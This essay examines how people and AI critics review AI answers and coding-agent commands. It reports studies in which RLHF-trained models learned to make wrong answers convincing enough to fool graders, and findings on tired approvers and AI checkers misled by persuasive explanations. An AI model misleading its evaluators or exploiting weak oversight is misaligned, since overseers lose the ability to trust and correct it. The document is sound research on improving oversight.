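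People can also recognise a test when they know the person conducting it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes covert tests run by local airport staff, who often struggled to find role players the screeners would not know. When an outside contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials took this as a sign that the local tests had not stayed secret.

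An insurer that tests its own doctors has another reason to make the tests easy. British airports test screeners with an approved library of false weapons, which the Department for Transport lists in *Threat image projection library software*. An insurance regulator could supply planted denials in the same way.

In an office, a case number out of sequence could reveal that a file was planted. A conscientious officer might also find out by trying to phone the applicant, who does not exist. The software could end the test when she looks up the applicant's phone number and record that she tried to call, since the council wants her to do so.

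Planting errors changes how officers review, even if the errors are perfectly disguised. If 1% of real recommendations are flawed and the council plants about two more per hundred, officers encounter flaws roughly three times as often. Their score measures how well they review at that higher rate, and they could well catch a smaller share of flaws if the planting stopped. A permanent programme that plants errors at a low rate is therefore more informative than a yearly campaign.

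It is fair to object that planted files take staff time, but re-examining real files would take more. Suppose preparing a planted file takes three hours and each of ten officers spends 15 minutes on it. Ten files then take 55 hours and give 100 results. If 1% of real recommendations are flawed, the council would have to re-examine about 10,000 files to observe officers' decisions on 100 flaws. It should still re-examine a few real files at random, because they can contain kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

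The programme also needs maintenance. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no planted-image results in 2013. Officials blamed new X-ray machines on which the feature had to be switched off, and older ones whose results staff had to upload by hand.

A planted error must never harm a real person. At the airport, the false gun disappears from the screen and the screener checks the real bag again. If the council planted an error in a live application and the officer missed it, the council could send a refusal to a woman who needs help with dressing. The council should therefore use only invented applicants, and its software should block letters and payments for their files whatever the officer decides. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep the list of planted files and confirm that each one has been closed.

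## Human graders and approvers of AI systems, and AI critics that assist them

While a company is building a language model, it pays people to judge the model's answers and trains the model on their judgments. If these graders keep approving the same kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer more often.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Graders read two answers to a question and choose the better one, or score each answer. The company uses these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much a grader would like an answer, and then repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The scores reflect whether people would approve of an answer, which usually but not always matches whether it is right.

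Suppose graders approve 95% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. They approve 73% of its answers overall. Training could raise the approval rate to 83% by making the model right 78% of the time. It could also leave accuracy at 60% and make the wrong answers convincing enough for graders to approve 65% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, and on hard questions the second may be easier to learn.

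### Wrong answers after training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the second change in two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and giving an argument for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

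| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted approval by people who had judged similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, predicted votes on a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

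The models' accuracy hardly changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, the share of all answers that evaluators misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and tested them slightly more.

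When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests instead of using human ratings, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly run a few simple tests.

Three minutes is not enough time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the reading task shows what happens when a full check is impossible. But the judgments behind the first reward came from people with no time limit, which suggests that more time would not remove the problem. The 24-point rise is good evidence that the effect exists, but a poor guide to its size in current products, because the study covered only two tasks and used models with about seven billion parameters, far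 fewer than today's leading ones.

Newer work casts doubt on whether graders' choices express settled opinions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. That matters little if the two texts were about equally good, but a company that trains on such choices treats each as a real preference. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal had fallen by half when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, yet accuracy on the standard test had barely changed.

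In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent graders from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of graders can therefore determine what a model learns to treat as harmful, though this result does not show that the remaining graders were right.

### A second AI that points out flaws

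Graders who miss errors might catch more if another AI pointed them out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including in summaries that people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

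McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested AI critics on computer code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs ChatGPT had written, and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. It caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

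CriticGPT reported far more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who started from its draft wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they made fewer false claims. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing flaws that didn't exist.

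Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also report more false ones, and the best balance depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 answers are flawed, it raises 400 correct warnings and 100 false ones. If only 2% are flawed, it raises 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones. A reviewer who finds that about 12 in 13 warnings are false may well stop reading them. McAleese and colleagues measured bug detection on programs with known bugs, which is closer to the first case than the second.

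They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a grader had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other graders reassessed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some graders may have accepted the critique without checking it. Still, a critic that leads people to four times as many apparent errors is useful for deciding which answers to review again.

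### Whether a critic notices omissions

A critic can find a missing fact only if it has access to a source that contains it. CriticGPT received a question and an answer. A critic that received only the home-care request and the recommended refusal could flag that something might have happened since the spring, but it would need the whole file to find the hospital letter.

The format of a critique can also make omissions harder to flag. Each of CriticGPT's comments refers to a quoted passage from the answer. This works for a faulty line of code, and even for a missing safety check, because the comment can go beside the line that needs the check. But when a recommendation never mentions a document, there is no corresponding passage to attach a comment to. Saunders and colleagues also note that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. Litvak's AI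 reviewers all missed the same seven omissions.

AI reviewers can also too readily accept that nothing is missing. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code, using notes from an analysis program. When notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, the models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than they did with true notes about the same code. Notes falsely stating that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

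If the same holds for other documents, a sentence such as "there is no later medical evidence" could stop a critic from looking for the hospital letter. Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. Having one model verify each note in a separate step, and then showing it which notes had failed, raised its accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model improved by about half as much, which could have been chance.

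### Deferring to the helper

If graders simply accept what an AI critic reports, they may over-rely on the critic instead of on the system they are grading. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation "might always defer to the AI assistant".

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised total accuracy to 89.3%.

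The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing AI cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | No significant change | No significant change |

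The AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong, as explanations did with the medical students. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With quotations alone, people and AI together reached 91.3%. For the council, the equivalent would be a critic that shows the officer passages from the file and leaves the conclusion to her.

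The benefit disappeared in a later round. People from the same pool had become better at the task, scoring 82.7% on the full set without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. Practice probably explains the improvement, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. A company that tests a critic with new graders should therefore test it again once they have experience.

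### Debate, and research that confirms a wrong answer

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. In earlier experiments, debate helped people more than listening to a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half of the time. But such an AI is a weak baseline, and reviewers usually work with one they know is mostly right.

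Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them question an AI that answered about three quarters of them correctly. People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI's answers.

Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for the others). They were more accurate when the AI was wrong, without a matching loss when it was right, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. In the study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, reading two opposing arguments made no difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

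*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also supports showing both sides. It measured false trust, the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. False trust was lowest when people saw points for and against an answer, and very high when they saw only points in its favour. However, the AI was wrong half the time. Someone who believed every answer would have had a false trust of 50% in this study, but only 5% with an AI that was right 95% of the time, so two-sided arguments have more room to help when the AI is often wrong.

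In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time and money. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was, read the AI's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final estimate. The AI was again right three quarters of the time, and the freelancers knew it was sometimes wrong. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer.

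The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Another explanation is that someone who looks up four statements in an answer and finds them all correct has some reason to trust the fifth. This also fits the council officer who confirms every reason for the refusal. Either way, extra time for checking can make reviewers more confident in a mistaken answer if they spend it on the statements the AI included.

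Half of the freelancers also received questions, written by the AI, that they could research to check its answer. They scored 73%, and those without the questions scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help, so better questions might have helped more. A comparison group of ten people never saw the AI's answers and also averaged 73%, but two of them scored higher than all 106 people who did. With only ten people, that could be luck, but it is a reason not to show some reviewers the AI's answer.

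Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI did better than people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the advantage of working with the AI may have come from people answering what they already knew and copying the AI on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can judge the arguments of a stronger AI.

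### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents review actions as well as answers. A coding agent may need to delete files, install software or send data over the internet, and in its most cautious mode it asks the user for permission first. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

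Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Planting a dangerous command is a better test of how carefully people review. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A language model used as an automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

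Of the 116 dangerous commands the checker let through, testers refused only six, or about 5%. Adding these testers to the checker would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, although those who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the checker, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing, so programmers protecting their own files would probably catch more. But the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Users' own settings are also consistent with the results, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software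 development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that fatigue and lack of expertise lead users to approve commands they do not fully understand. Their AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, an even higher share than Anthropic's users approve. But it refused 90.3% of invented test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. Anthropic used different test cases, so this figure does not show which company's checker is better.

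In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, its AI checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic does not let the checker read the agent's own explanations or the results of its commands, because the checker performed worse with access to them. This suggests that persuasive reasons can mislead AI reviewers as well as human ones.

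### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Approving commands may leave people less able to judge them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice at it and loses track of what is happening. When something goes wrong, she has to intervene with less skill and less knowledge of the situation than if she had done the work herself.

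Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of good work and trains the agent on them, it will reward whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The experiment by Wen and colleagues makes this plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened in any product. A developer could guard against it by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them.

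There is less evidence for lasting loss of skill than for inattention. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but they might have recovered after a night's sleep. Much of the other evidence comes from programmers' self-reports and studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. A closer parallel is the study of Polish doctors who, after their clinics introduced AI, found fewer growths when working without it than they had before. But the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues improved over several rounds, even though many had AI help. They still had to reach a verdict on every sentence, whereas someone who clicks "approve" may never form one. The type of work AI leaves to people may matter more than how long they use it.

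Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, and tests bear on some of them.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users record their own view before they see the agent's | One of three designs that together reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, but no overall benefit with heart sounds |
| Planted errors, followed by a break or retraining for those who miss them | Good for measuring detection, with weaker evidence that they improve it |
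| Approval of a plan or a finished batch of work in place of each command | Users reject plans far more often than commands, but may not catch more errors |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Detection was lower late in long sessions, but Anthropic did not test whether a break restores it |
| Regular practice without AI | The Polish study suggests a need for it, but did not test it |
| Rewards for careful review in place of output targets | Larger rewards reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments |

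They also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's reports become easier to skim as its users tire. Both ideas are new and untested. The researchers acknowledge that such records amount to workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to improve their numbers. For example, an officer who knew the council counted her questions could ask more of them without reading the replies.

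One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to assess, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The reply is reasonable, but it is as much a reason to ask people for approval less often as to train them better. Mitchell and colleagues themselves want agents to act without approval within set limits, so that users can save their attention for decisions that require judgment.

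AI checkers can greatly reduce the number of requests a person has to review. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need approval. The AI reviewer refuses seven, and Codex finds a safer alternative for four of those, leaving three for a person to review. That person is likely to take three requests more seriously than 720, and a larger share of them will be dangerous. But she will have followed almost none of the work that led to them, so each request has to include what the agent was trying to do and what the command would change.
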